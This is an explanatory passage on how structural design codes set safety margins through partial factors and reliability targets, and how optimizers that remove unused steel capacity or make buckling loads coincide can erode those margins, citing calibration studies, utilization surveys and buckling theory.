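# Optimization and the safety margins of engineering design codes

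## How a design code sets its safety margin

A design code is a set of rules, often with the force of law, that a building, bridge or ship must satisfy before it counts as safe. Committees of engineers write the rules. Other engineers apply them by estimating the forces each part of a structure will have to carry and the forces it can carry, then checking that the second exceeds the first by a required margin. The committees set those margins with the structures of their own day in mind, but designs can now come from optimizers. An optimizer is any procedure, from a mathematical program to an AI agent, that searches for the cheapest or lightest design that meets given constraints. When the constraints are the rules of a code, the cheapest design usually only just satisfies them.

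Suppose an engineer designs an office floor with the same stock beam throughout, so that one beam needs 80 percent of the capacity the code allows and the others need less. An optimizer then redesigns the floor, trimming each beam until it needs 100 percent. This percentage is called the beam's utilization, and the unused capacity is its slack. Both designs meet the code, but whether both are as safe as its writers intended depends on what they assumed when they set the margin, particularly whether they counted on the slack.

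### Limit states and partial factors

Codes organize their checks around limit states, conditions in which a structure no longer does its job. *Eurocode* (2002), the standard EN 1990, underlies all the structural codes of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It distinguishes ultimate limit states, which involve collapse or something close to it, from serviceability limit states, in which the structure still stands but sags, shakes or cracks more than its users can accept. The margins discussed here guard mainly against collapse.

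Neither loads nor strengths are fixed quantities. The heaviest snow in fifty years differs from one fifty-year stretch to the next, and two beams from the same mill differ in strength. To spare designers from working with whole probability distributions, a code replaces each uncertain quantity with one cautious number, its characteristic value. For a load this is a high value that the real load has only a small chance of exceeding during a stated reference period. For a material it is a low strength that nearly every specimen exceeds. Partial factors then add a further margin to each, and the check on a member becomes

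Rk / γM ≥ γF × Ek

where Rk is the characteristic strength, Ek the effect of the characteristic load on the member, and γM and γF are the partial factors, both usually above 1. Utilization is the right-hand side divided by the left. American codes follow the same logic but write the strength factor as a multiplier below 1, the resistance factor φ.

Older codes used a single safety factor for everything, and committees adjusted it by experience. According to Teichgräber's *On the edge of structural code development* (2024), the British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, during a steel shortage, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.8 for members pulled along their length and 1.6 for members that bend. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both cases. Nobody could say what probability of failure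 any of these numbers implied. Bruce Ellingwood, the engineer who led the American move away from such factors, writes in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that such a factor "simply represented a value judgment". He adds that this kind of judgment works well while technology is stable or changes slowly, because committees have time to learn from what happens to real structures.

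A single safety factor also protects unevenly. A 1980 study by Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell for the US National Bureau of Standards contains a simple example. The weight of a tall structure presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls up on one edge with 500. The difference is a tension of 100, half of what the material can bear, so the structure appears to have a safety factor of 2. If the wind pulls 20 percent harder, with 600, the net tension doubles to 200, leaving no margin. Partial factors deal with this by increasing the wind load used in the calculation, which is hard to predict, and leaving the helpful weight unchanged or reducing it.

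### The reliability index

Designers see only the partial factors. Behind them lies a calculation of the chance that the load exceeds the strength, which code committees carry out so that designers need not. Committees usually report the result as the reliability index β, defined by

β = −Φ⁻¹(P)

where P is the probability of failure and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the margin between strength and load follows a normal curve, β is simply the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. The scale is steep. A β of 2.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 in 1,000, a β of 3.8 to about 7 in 100,000, and a β of 4.8 to less than 1 in a million.

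One example will serve from here on. Let load and strength both follow lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow normal curves. Let the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, be 0.20 for the load and 0.10 for the strength. The member fails when the logarithm of strength divided by load drops below zero. That logarithm has a standard deviation of √(ln(1 + 0.20²) + ln(1 + 0.10²)) = 0.222, so

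β = ln(median strength / median load) / 0.222

For a β of 3.8 the logarithm has to be about 0.84, and the median strength about 2.32 times the median load.

The code splits the ratio of 2.32 between its characteristic values and its partial factors, so designers never use the figure directly. Suppose the code takes as characteristic strength the value that 95 percent of members exceed, which is 0.85 times the median, and as characteristic load the value that only 5 percent of fifty-year maximum loads exceed, which is 1.39 times the median. These two cautious choices account for a good part of the ratio, and the partial factors, multiplied together, have to supply the remaining factor of 1.42.

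The formula also shows how much slack increases safety. A member at a utilization of 0.80 has a median strength 2.90 times the median load, compared with 2.32 times at full utilization. Its β rises from 3.8 to 4.8, and its probability of failure falls by a factor of about ninety. By this calculation, the beam with the highest utilization on the first office floor is far safer than any beam on the second. But the second floor is less safe than intended only if the committee needed the extra point of β to reach its target.

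A β of 3.8 is useful for comparing designs under common assumptions, but it is a poor forecast of how many buildings will collapse. In *Structural Safety Criteria*, Köhler (2025) considers a load and a strength that follow normal distributions with coefficients of variation of 0.34 and 0.10. A β of 3.8 then requires an average strength about 2.6 times the average load. With lognormal distributions and the same coefficients of variation, the required ratio rises to about 3.5. Data on ordinary loads and strengths are rarely enough to determine which distribution is right so far out in the tails. Köhler therefore treats a reliability requirement as relative to the simplified model behind it, not as an absolute property of the structure. β also excludes gross errors in design and construction, which CEN leaves to supervision and inspection.

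### Calibrating the factors

Calibration means choosing partial factors so that designs made with them come close to a target β. The 1980 American study set out the procedure in full. According to NIST, Ellingwood took on the task in 1978 because separate committees for steel, concrete and timber were each moving toward probability-based rules and risked adopting incompatible loads. The other three engineers joined him at the Bureau in the summer of 1979.

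The National Bureau of Standards team began with typical beams, columns, walls and connections in steel, reinforced and prestressed concrete, aluminium, masonry and glued-laminated timber. It gave each member exactly the strength that the 1979 rules required. For example, under one of the design methods then in use for steel, the team set the strength at 1.7 times the sum of the dead load (the weight of the structure itself) and the live load (people and their belongings). It repeated this for a range of ratios between the two loads.

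The team then estimated the uncertainties in strength and load. For most members, it multiplied the nominal strength by three ratios: tested to predicted strength, actual to nominal material strength, and actual to nominal dimensions. For an ordinary compact steel beam these averaged 1.02, 1.05 and 1.00, so real beams were on average about 7 percent stronger than their nominal value, with a coefficient of variation of 0.13. Dead load varied little, with a coefficient of 0.10. The coefficient was 0.25 for the largest live load in fifty years, 0.37 for the largest wind load, and more than 1 for the earthquake load.

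The team used these figures to compute β for existing designs and found that it varied widely. It was 1.5 for some metal tension members and above 7 for some masonry walls. A typical steel beam under dead and live load had a β of 3.1, while a concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement had only 2.0. β also varied by location. For a steel beam under earthquake load, it was 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. But many common members had values between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession was content with them, so the team set targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations that included wind, and 1.75 for those that included earthquakes.

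The last step was to find the factors. In principle every design situation has its own ideal set, but a code that changed its factors with every ratio of live to dead load would be unusable. The team therefore looked for one fixed set that minimized

I = Σ pi (Ri* − Ri)²

Here Ri* is the strength that would give situation i exactly the target β, Ri is the strength that the fixed factors require, and pi is a weight for how common the situation is. For steel under dead and live load, the weight was 35 percent for members whose live load is twice their dead load and 3 percent for members whose live load is five times their dead load. The engineers called these weights their best estimates and acknowledged that they had little data to support them. This work led to the rule that a member must carry 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load. The calculated optimum for the dead load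 factor was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would accept such a low number and set it at 1.2.

The new factors entered the American load standard in 1982. They stayed essentially unchanged through the following editions, and code writers in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe, among others, adopted similar combinations, according to NIST. Committees have since varied the mathematics, and in the version that Teichgräber describes as common, they minimize the weighted sum of (βi − βtarget)², the squared gap between each situation's β and the target. The target is typically the average β of designs made under the existing code, so each new code aims for the same level of safety as the one before.

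An annex to EN 1990 gives the European targets, which depend on the loss of life and money a failure would cause. The probabilities below follow from the definition of β.

| Reliability class | Typical structures | β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | β over 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | about 5 in 10,000 | 4.2 |
| RC2 | Homes, offices | 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 | 4.7 |
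| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | about 9 in 1,000,000 | 5.2 |

CEN presents these values as recommended minimums and considers that the standard factors generally give a β above 3.8 over fifty years. For the highest class, a designer may multiply the unfavourable loads by a further 1.1. In the running example, this raises β by about 0.4, close to the half-point step between classes. One way the annex allows the factors to be set is by calibration to "a long experience of building tradition", which is the American approach.

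Some have objected to basing safety margins on tradition. Rosenblueth (1976), in *Towards Optimum Design Through Building Codes*, argued that the main purpose of a code should be to produce optimum structures for society as a whole, including future generations, and that intuitive adjustment of reliability levels was inadequate. On this view, a committee should raise the required strength until the next unit of it costs more than the failures it prevents. Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora, in *Economically Optimum Structural Design*, applied this approach to the roof of an open stadium for 4,000 spectators. They priced the steel, the lost events and the likely deaths, and found an optimum β of 3.3 to 3.7 over fifty years, well below the 4.3 that the European table gives for the highest class. The optimum was lower because this roof is most likely to fail under heavy snow, when the stands are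 nearly always empty. Their result supports Köhler's (2020) more general point, in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, that a numerical target applies only to situations sufficiently similar to those from which it was derived.

### Designs exactly at the limit

The calibration procedure addresses the worry about the second office floor fairly directly, because the sample members in a calibration have no slack. The American team gave each one the minimum strength that the code allowed, computed its β, and used the results to set the new factors. European practice follows the same convention. Köhler states that the design criterion corresponds to the required reliability when design strength equals design load. Teichgräber assumes that equality in deriving his general formula for the failure probability of a code-compliant member, and notes that it is usually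 also the most material-efficient choice. A beam at a utilization of 1.0 is thus the kind of beam the committee used to set the factors. In the running example, it has a ratio of 2.32 and a β of 3.8, as intended, and the slack in the first floor provides extra safety that the code does not require.

This reply is sound for a familiar member in a familiar kind of building. It does not cover every design an optimizer can reach, partly because it concerns one member at a time. In a note to its table, CEN states that the reliability requirements relate to structural members, and Teichgräber confirms that the method does not verify the system as a whole. The code treats a frame with every member at its limit the same as a frame with only one there, although the first has many more places where a slightly weak piece could meet a slightly heavy load. What happens after one member fails depends on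 whether the load has other paths to follow, called redundancy, which the calibration does not measure.

The target is also an average, and individual members differ from it. In the running example, with the characteristic values kept at the same 5 percent levels and the combined factor at 1.42, β is 4.8 if the load has a coefficient of variation of 0.10. If the coefficient is 0.30, β is 3.2 and the probability of failure is nearly nine times the intended one. Both members have a utilization of exactly 1.0. Real codes narrow such differences by using separate factors for dead and live load, but the National Bureau of Standards team accepted that any fixed set of factors would leave some deviation from the target.

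Human designers collectively cover the range of situations in roughly the proportions assumed in the calibration, so surpluses and shortfalls in strength can balance out across a country's buildings. An optimizer's designs need not follow those proportions. It selects the cheapest design the rules allow, so it tends to favour types of member for which the rules require too little strength. The formula for I does not prevent this, because it penalizes a shortfall in strength no more than an equal surplus. The American engineers knew that they could have penalized shortfalls more heavily, but they chose the simpler function for a first generation of rules.

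Making a structure lighter can in itself make it less reliable. The National Bureau of Standards study compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow with the same allowable stresses, one a heavy beam and slab, the other a thin folded plate. The thin roof has the higher probability of failure because most of its load is snow, which is much harder to predict than the weight of the concrete that makes up most of the heavy roof's load. The comparison uses the older single-factor method, and partial factors exist largely to correct this difference in reliability. But the correction is tuned to the range of load ratios in the structures engineers were designing at the time, and the team found its results considerably more sensitive to that range than to the weighting of the ratios within it. An optimization search that removes dead weight moves the design toward the edge of that range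 and may well take it outside.

Relying on past practice can also mislead, because a building's safety record depends on more than its calculated β. When the β for wind and earthquake came out low, the National Bureau of Standards team considered raising it but decided not to, because "structures do not seem to experience problems". Taken at face value, the earthquake target of 1.75 means a failure probability of about 4 percent in fifty years, which few people would accept for an office. The engineers suspected that the true risk was lower, because cladding shares the load and stronger members help weaker ones. This is plausible, but the good record belongs to complete buildings, with partitions, spare members and often some unused strength, while the β describes a single member at its limit. Cautious simplifications in the load models may also have added what engineers call hidden safety.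 If a new design keeps the calculated β but removes these other sources of safety, the record of older buildings is not evidence that it is safe.

Most calibrations also assume that the effect of a load grows in proportion to the load. Bakeer (2022), in *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems*, points out that committees have repeatedly calibrated load factors on a linear formula, and argues that the resulting factors are not directly suitable for nonlinear structures. For example, when a beam also carries a compressive force along its length, it bows as the load rises and the force acts on the bow, so the bending grows faster than the load. A designer who multiplies the load by 1.5 before analysing the beam will get a larger bending moment than one who analyses the beam first and multiplies the result. EN 1990 has simplified rules for choosing when to apply the factor,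 which Bakeer considers inadequate once several loads act together. The error can make a structure either wasteful or unsafe. It grows with slenderness, and a search for the lightest structure tends to produce slender parts.

Under EN 1990, a design that follows the rules meets the requirements only if certain assumptions also hold. CEN's first assumption is that "appropriately qualified and experienced personnel" choose the structural system and carry out the design. Builders must also have the appropriate skill, someone must supervise and check the work, and the owner must maintain the structure. The revised standard keeps the assumption about designers. Its final draft, as described in *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a page from the Italian standards body UNI, adds that designers exercise reasonable skill and care, based on the knowledge and good practice generally available at the time.

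The clause covers the choice of structural system as well as the sizing of members. An experienced engineer can reject a frame that seems to have too few columns even though every member passes, a safeguard that partial factors don't provide. The clause doesn't forbid software, and engineers have long used programs to size beams within a layout they chose themselves. If an optimizer also chooses the layout, the assumption holds only to the extent that a qualified person understands the result well enough to have rejected it.

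## Unused strength in steel buildings

Engineers leave more unused capacity in real steel buildings than the office-floor example suggests. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, obtained the designs of 23 steel-framed buildings, mainly schools, offices and housing, from three leading British engineering firms. For each beam, they calculated the ratio of demand to capacity for bending, shear, axial force, buckling, buckling combined with bending, and sagging, and took the highest of the six ratios as the beam's utilization. The average utilization across 10,130 beams was 0.40.

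In that figure, a short tie counts as much as a main girder. The mass-weighted average utilization was 0.54, so designers had apparently taken more care over the heavy beams. Averages for individual buildings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90. In a typical building, 39 percent of the beams had a utilization of 0.20 or less, and only 18 percent were above 0.80. Columns averaged 0.49.

Moynihan and Allwood left out another 2,657 beams, most of them because the calculation gave a utilization above 1.00. They assumed that the engineers had later replaced these beams with larger ones. The replacements were probably fairly close to the limit, so omitting them makes the average somewhat too low. But for some beams the utilization figure measures sagging rather than strength, and these use even less of their strength than the figure implies.

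Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2018), in *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases*, repeated the exercise on the floors of 27 British buildings. They entered each floor plan into commercial design software, recalculated the beams and added a check on vibration. They then multiplied each beam's mass by its unused fraction and found that 36 percent of the steel was unused, compared with 46 percent in the earlier study. Utilization averaged 0.76 for beams that engineers had chosen with a computer model of the whole frame and 0.64 for the rest, which were mostly sized by hand. The use of a model may not explain all of this difference, because the buildings designed with one were all educational and dated from 2012 or later, while most of the others were commercial and many were older.

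Both studies measured utilization against the load each designer had specified, which was often more than the code required. Drewniok, Campbell and Orr report in *The Lightest Beam Method* that floor loads in the two studies averaged 4.5 and 4.3 kilonewtons per square metre, including partitions, while the code requires 3.5. The buildings therefore had even more unused strength when measured against the code's loads.

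### Why engineers leave slack

Moynihan and Allwood attribute most of the unused strength to rationalization, the practice of sizing the most heavily loaded beam and then using the same section for its neighbours. In a typical building, the five most common sections accounted for about three-quarters of the beams, and identical beams side by side had very different utilizations. The researchers also interviewed an engineer from each project. Some had repeated sections to buy steel in bulk and avoid mix-ups on site, or had chosen larger sections that were easier to connect. Most were still surprised that average utilization was so low.

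Repetition saves labour, which has become expensive relative to steel. Moynihan and Allwood cite an estimate that the ratio of fabrication labour costs to material costs in Britain rose from 1 in 1960 to 2.88 in 1990. Design time is expensive too. An estimate in the trade magazine Construction Management put a tonne of structural steel at £600 to £700, about the same as a day of a design engineer's time. A day of design work therefore loses money if it saves less than a tonne of steel, though that would change if an AI agent could do the work for almost nothing. The engineer for the one building that averaged 0.90 reported that there had been time to design thoroughly and no late changes.

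Dunant and colleagues doubt that repeating the same section across many beams is the main cause of unused strength. They reasoned that if it were, regular buildings would have higher utilization than complicated ones, because one section can suit many of their beams. One of their four measures of regularity was how small a text file listing every beam became when compressed. None of the measures correlated with utilization, and neither did the building's cost per square metre. Fabricators told them that ordering fewer types of section earns only a small discount, since automated machines can easily process different sections. The clearest pattern was a peak in the distribution of utilization at about 0.8, with a sharp drop above it. The team concluded that engineers deliberately stay below 0.8 in case the requirements change during the project.

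The missing correlation is fairly weak evidence against repetition, because the sample was small and the measures describe the list of sections more than the geometry of the building, as Dunant and colleagues acknowledge. *Rationalisation versus optimisation* (Poole, 2020) reports a more direct test, but on only one structure. Ian Poole, an engineer at Mott MacDonald, returned to a single-storey building completed in 2019, with spans of about 70 metres, 2,500 tonnes of steel and an average utilization of 0.56. He kept the form and the code requirements but allowed many more members to have their own section. This raised average utilization by 0.30 and cut the steel by an estimated 34 percent. The steelwork contractor expected little effect on the construction schedule. Repetition therefore explained most of the slack in that building. Poole suggests that caution typically keeps maximum utilization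 near 0.8, while repetition lowers the average to about 0.6. Both surveys are compatible with this.

When engineers explain why they make members stronger than necessary, they mostly mention caution. In *Minimising energy in construction*, Orr, Drewniok and colleagues surveyed 129 practitioners, about three-quarters of them in Britain. Asked for the main reason, 30 percent said that the span, loading or layout might change before construction. Another 19 percent liked to have spare capacity just in case, and 17 percent thought the building might change use. In a separate question, 60 percent agreed that possible construction errors influenced the sizes they chose. Yet 55 percent said that utilization in their designs was normally close to 1, so many of them probably underestimate the spare capacity they leave.

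An optimizer leaves strength unused for these reasons only if someone writes them into its constraints. It can size every beam separately with little extra work, which removes the unused strength that comes from repeating beam sizes. It also removes the extra strength that engineers leave out of caution, unless an engineer caps the utilization ratio at 0.8.

### Beams limited by sag and vibration

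Even the lightest beam that the code allows may have strength to spare, because it can reach a serviceability limit first. A beam resting on a support at each end, with a load w per metre and a span L, sags at the middle by

δ = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

where E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the size and shape of the cross-section. The bending moment, which the beam's strength has to resist, is wL²/8. Doubling the span under the same load multiplies the bending moment by four and the sag by sixteen. Designers usually limit sag to a fraction of the span, such as 1/360, so the permitted sag only doubles. Long beams therefore tend to reach the sag limit while they still have strength in reserve. According to Drewniok and colleagues, this limit or the one on vibration usually determines the size of floor beams longer than 6 or 7 metres. Stronger steel doesn't help, since E is practically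 the same for every grade.

Beams must also be stiff enough to meet the vibration limit. British engineers have traditionally required each floor beam to have a natural frequency of at least 4 hertz, so that footsteps do not make the floor resonate. They estimate the frequency as 18/√δ, where δ is the beam's sag in millimetres under the permanent load and a tenth of the live load, so the beam can sag by at most about 20 millimetres under that load.

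Drewniok and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that finds the lightest standard section that passes every check. They applied it to 441 beams from the buildings in Dunant's study, none of which relied on the concrete slab for strength. Under the original design criteria, the sections it chose used 26.5 percent less steel than the original beams. The utilization figures for the same beams had implied a saving of 35 percent, so surveys of utilization probably overstate how much steel designers could remove. One reason is that a beam's mass does not fall in proportion to its capacity.

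After this optimization, sag determined the size of 31 percent of the steel by mass, and vibration another 15 percent. When the researchers assumed that the steel had its average strength instead of the lower characteristic value, the saving rose by only 0.9 percentage points, because the serviceability limits prevented most further reductions. In the running example, a beam that reaches its sag limit at 70 percent of its strength has a β of 5.4, compared with 3.8 for a beam at full strength utilization.

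This extra safety is a by-product of rules about comfort, appearance and cracked plaster, and the Eurocodes leave the exact limits to the designer and client. With a looser rule for sag and a minimum frequency of 3 hertz, the tool saved 30.7 percent of the steel, and bending strength determined the size of 88 percent of what remained. With a stricter sag limit of 1/400 of the span under the total load, the saving fell to 12.6 percent and sag determined almost all the sizes. Drewniok and colleagues recommend loosening the limits to save carbon. Many engineers might agree, since 60 percent of those in Orr's survey would accept a floor exceeding its vibration limit for a few minutes a week or more. But a client who accepts a floor that vibrates more may not realize that the looser limit will also lead the optimizer to remove strength.

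### Slack and human error

At a strength utilization of 0.5, the beam in the running example has a median strength 4.64 times the median load. Its β is about 6.9, which corresponds to a failure probability of 2 in a trillion over fifty years. A real beam is more likely to fail than this, because β excludes gross errors such as a miscalculated load or a missing bar. Ana Bottle, writing for the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), lists human error, poor communication and design changes among the reasons buildings fail. Ordinary variation is so unlikely to make this beam fail that errors account for nearly all of the risk.

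The table shows what would happen to the running example over fifty years if one beam in a thousand contained an error that halved its strength. The rate is invented for illustration, and Orr and colleagues write that the profession does not know how many mistakes its calculations contain.

| Utilization | β of a sound beam | Failure probability, sound beam | β with strength halved | Failure probability, strength halved | Failure probability, all beams |
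|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 1 in 4 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 8 in 10 million | 1.7 | 1 in 20 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 2 in a trillion | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 7 in 100 million |

If an error halves a beam's strength, a beam designed at a utilization of 0.5 can still have the reliability index β that the code intended, but one designed at 1.0 has a one-in-four chance of failing. Across all beams, with and without errors, full utilization makes failure more than four times as likely as the code's target. The familiar ceiling of 0.8 brings the overall probability of failure slightly below the target, though different assumptions about errors could put it well above or below.

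Errors of this size do happen. In *What we're learning from CROSS*, the Institution of Structural Engineers reviewed two decades of reports to CROSS, a voluntary scheme for reporting safety concerns. The review describes a concrete slab built with less than half the required reinforcement after a modelling error went unchecked. The slab cracked and needed significant strengthening. ICE's *Design risk management* describes another case, involving a transfer slab, which supports columns that do not continue below it. The designer used a computer model of the whole building that assumed all the concrete was in place and hardened. This gave much lower loads on the slab than a conventional hand calculation, and a peer reviewer found several areas badly short of reinforcement. Both cases involve concrete, but engineers who design steel frames also rely on computer models and can make similar mistakes.

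Unused strength is unreliable protection against errors, however, because nobody has placed it where errors are most likely or most dangerous. Moynihan and Allwood found the lightly used beams mostly around the edges of floors and the heavily used ones toward the middle. If a designer underestimates the load on an entire floor, the beams in the middle may fail no matter how much spare strength the edge beams have.

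### Whether to design to the limit

The main argument for removing slack is that making steel releases a great deal of carbon dioxide. Moynihan and Allwood estimated that raising the mass-weighted utilization from 0.54 to 0.90, about the highest average the standard range of sections permits, would save 36 percent of the steel in beams. The same saving across all the steel used in buildings worldwide would avoid 214 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This figure is a rough extrapolation from 23 British buildings, and the tests with the lightest-beam tool suggest that it is too high. Drewniok and colleagues calculated that optimizing floor beams could save up to 35 percent of a frame's steel, but only about 5 percent of the carbon a building is responsible for over sixty years. Using less steel also saves money if the extra design and fabrication cost less than the steel saved.

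Supporters of lean design say that it does not reduce safety. Drewniok and colleagues call full utilization "perfectly safe". *Best practice for designing low embodied carbon steel buildings* (Balan, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a guide from two British steel industry bodies, advises designers to bring utilization as close to 1.0 as possible. Balan and colleagues argue that partial factors already provide the required reliability, which is right about ordinary variation in a familiar member. They also argue that real loads should never exceed the characteristic ones, but this is too strong, since real loads occasionally do. They oppose going below the code's floor loads, arguing that the calibrated reliability depends on them.

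Neither argument deals with gross errors. Poole does discuss them, and thinks slack partly causes them, because contractors who know that a design has spare capacity feel less pressure to get things right. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and the effect would have to be large to outweigh the protection shown in the table. Andrew Lawrence, a director at the engineering firm Arup, writes in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* (2023) that confidential reports and legal claims suggest an increase in design errors, and that some changes made for sustainability are inadvertently reducing safety. Some of the engineers in Orr's survey predicted that a rule against excess strength would lead to more mistakes and failures.

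British guidance in 2026 has addressed both concerns. In March, IStructE and its partners launched the first full version of a national standard for net zero buildings. IStructE's *The UK Net Zero Carbon Buildings Standard Version 1 launches* (2026) describes the standard as the first cross-industry definition of a building that keeps within science-based carbon limits. Such limits give designers a stronger reason to remove steel. In July, IStructE published guidance on designing and assessing concrete transfer slabs, the kind of member in the ICE case. This followed its 2024 guidance on new transfer slabs.

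Engineers could save most of the carbon and still keep unused strength where an error would be most dangerous. IStructE's *Structural safety when designing lean in the climate emergency* warns that small members have often led to connections that are impossible to design, and that engineers overlook how connections fail. Several tower cranes collapsed suddenly when the bolts at the foot of the mast pulled out, which larger bolts could have prevented with a trivial increase in carbon. An optimizer that minimizes weight would make those bolts as small as its constraints allow, so an engineer would have to set a lower maximum utilization for them before the search begins.

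## Stiffened panels and thin-walled columns optimized against buckling

A thin part in compression can fail by buckling while the stress in its material is still far below the material's strength. An upright plastic ruler pressed from above, for example, stays straight until the load reaches a certain level, then bows sideways. Bushnell (1981), in *Buckling of Shells*, explains why buckling can be so violent. A thin wall stores a lot of energy in compression while barely changing shape, but it has to deform much more to store the same energy in bending. When the compressed wall starts to bend, it therefore moves a long way, often suddenly.

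A straight column of length L that can rotate freely at both ends buckles at a load of

PE = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the cross-section, as in the formula for sag. The strength of the material does not appear.

Columns made of thin plates can also buckle locally, when the walls ripple in short waves while the column itself stays straight. Stiffened panels, the thin sheets with parallel ribs found in aircraft wings and ship hulls, can buckle in the same two ways. The sheet can ripple between the ribs, or the whole panel can bow. The ribs can also twist sideways.

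### The rule of equal buckling loads

Suppose a designer must choose the width of a square steel tube of fixed length and weight. A wider tube has its steel farther from the axis, so its overall buckling load rises with the square of the width. But its walls are also wider and thinner, so its local buckling load falls with the fourth power of the width. The tube fails at the lower of the two loads, so the best width appears to be the one that makes them equal. Making the tube 10 percent wider than this lowers its capacity by 32 percent, and making it 10 percent narrower lowers it by 19 percent.

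Engineers generalized this reasoning into the rule that a structure is lightest when all its failure modes occur at the same load. The rule is convenient because it replaces a search with a set of equations. *Optimum Design* (1966), a paper in the *Journal of the Structural Division*, found that it gives the true minimum weight for a large class of structures under a single load, but not for all.

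Optimizers tend to produce designs in which different buckling loads nearly coincide, even without being given that as a rule. In *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues note that a search constrained by first buckling, stress and stiffness typically ends with almost equal loads for local and overall buckling. Optimized trusses often have many bars that buckle at the same load. In each case, several of the code's checks would reach a utilization of 1.0 together.

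### How the two kinds of buckling interact

Either kind of buckling is fairly harmless alone. A flat plate that has rippled can usually carry more load, and a column that has begun to bow still carries roughly its buckling load. *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (Van der Neut, 1969) showed that the combination can be dangerous. Its model column has two flange plates joined by webs that only make the flanges act together.

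No real column is perfectly straight. A load P increases an initial bow w0 by about w0 / (PE/P − 1), where PE is the overall buckling load. The increase equals w0 at half the buckling load and nine times w0 at 90 percent of it. Bowing adds compression to the flange on the inside of the curve. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, describes how the ripples then grow on that side and shrink on the other. Rippling makes the flange less stiff, which lowers the overall buckling load. The column then bows further under the same applied load, which deepens the ripples and reduces the stiffness again.

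A short calculation shows how this can end in sudden collapse. Suppose that a rippled plate keeps half its stiffness, as Lillico and colleagues assumed for their panel. When both flanges of a perfectly straight column reach their local buckling load, the slightest bow compresses one flange further, which resists with half its original stiffness, and relieves the other, which resists with its full stiffness. Together they resist bending with two-thirds of the original stiffness, so the overall buckling load drops to two-thirds of PE. If the column is carrying more than that, it collapses at once. Columns are therefore in danger when their local buckling load is between two-thirds of PE and PE. A column with equal local and overall buckling loads, which is ideal according to the rule, is at the top of this range.

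According to Byskov, later analyses by several methods confirmed that van der Neut's column can be sensitive or insensitive to imperfections, depending on the ratio of the two loads. Warner Koiter, the Dutch engineer who founded the theory of imperfection sensitivity in his 1945 thesis, and others discussed the design with equal loads as the "naive optimum". Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt developed a theory of coinciding modes in a 1973 book. The next year, their paper *Dangers of structural optimization* warned that optimizing against buckling brings the failure loads together, and so tends to produce the structures that imperfections weaken most.

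The interaction between local and overall buckling is well established, though some early calculations exaggerated its danger. *Local–global mode interaction* (2014) models a plate with ribs in which overall buckling alone is weakly stable and local buckling alone is strongly stable. Together they are highly unstable, and the model agrees closely with physical experiments and detailed computer analysis. Byskov points out that the first studies of truss columns overestimated the sensitivity because they treated each flange as if it were cut at every joint. Another early study, of a stiffened panel, left out a stabilizing effect.

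### Koiter's laws

Koiter worked out how much strength a small imperfection costs. Let q be the size of the buckle and ε the size of the imperfection, both measured against a reference dimension such as the thickness of the wall. If the structure loses strength equally whichever way it buckles, the load it can support is approximately

P / Pc = 1 − aq² − ε/q

where Pc is the buckling load of the perfect structure and a measures how quickly strength falls as the buckle grows. The imperfection term matters most while the buckle is small, and the aq² term takes over later, so the load rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the height of the peak:

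Pmax / Pc = 1 − cε^(2/3)

where c depends on a. Some structures are weaker in one direction. Bushnell's example is a flat sheet riveted to a corrugated one, whose parts press together when the panel buckles one way and separate when it buckles the other. For such structures aq replaces aq², and the loss becomes cε^(1/2).

With a coefficient of one, an imperfection of 0.01 reduces the strength by 4.6 percent under the two-thirds law and 10 percent under the square-root law. If the loss were proportional to the imperfection, it would be 1 percent. These laws also limit the benefit of more careful manufacturing. Under the square-root law, halving the imperfection reduces the loss only from 10 to 7 percent, and reducing the loss to 1 percent would require an imperfection a hundred times smaller.

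In the running example, if a code's strength formula left out a 10 percent loss, β would fall from 3.8 to 3.3 and failure would become about six times as likely. The coefficient can also be much greater than one. Peek and Triantafyllidis note in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* that imperfections can cut the capacity of a compressed cylinder by a factor of five or more. They also cite a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at an estimated 40 percent of the theoretical buckling load of a perfect dome. They do not attribute this failure to optimization, but it shows how much strength a light lattice can lose. A member in the running example with only 40 percent of its expected strength would be more likely than not to fail within fifty years.

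Peek and Triantafyllidis found that in trusses whose bars all buckle together, slightly curved bars and off-centre connections reduce strength according to the two-thirds law. Misplaced joints and bars of the wrong length have a much smaller effect, at most roughly proportional to the size of the error.

A similar loss occurs when overall buckling coincides with yielding, the point at which the material starts to deform permanently. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, studied a column fixed at its base. In what they call naive optimization, the designer chooses the column's width and grade of material so that the yield load and the elastic buckling load both equal the design load. If the column is ten times as long as it is wide and leans by 1 in 200, their simpler equation gives a maximum load of 67 percent of the design load,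 falling to 55 percent for a column twice as slender. The real values would be lower, because this equation ignores how compression reduces a column's bending strength.

### Tests on optimized panels

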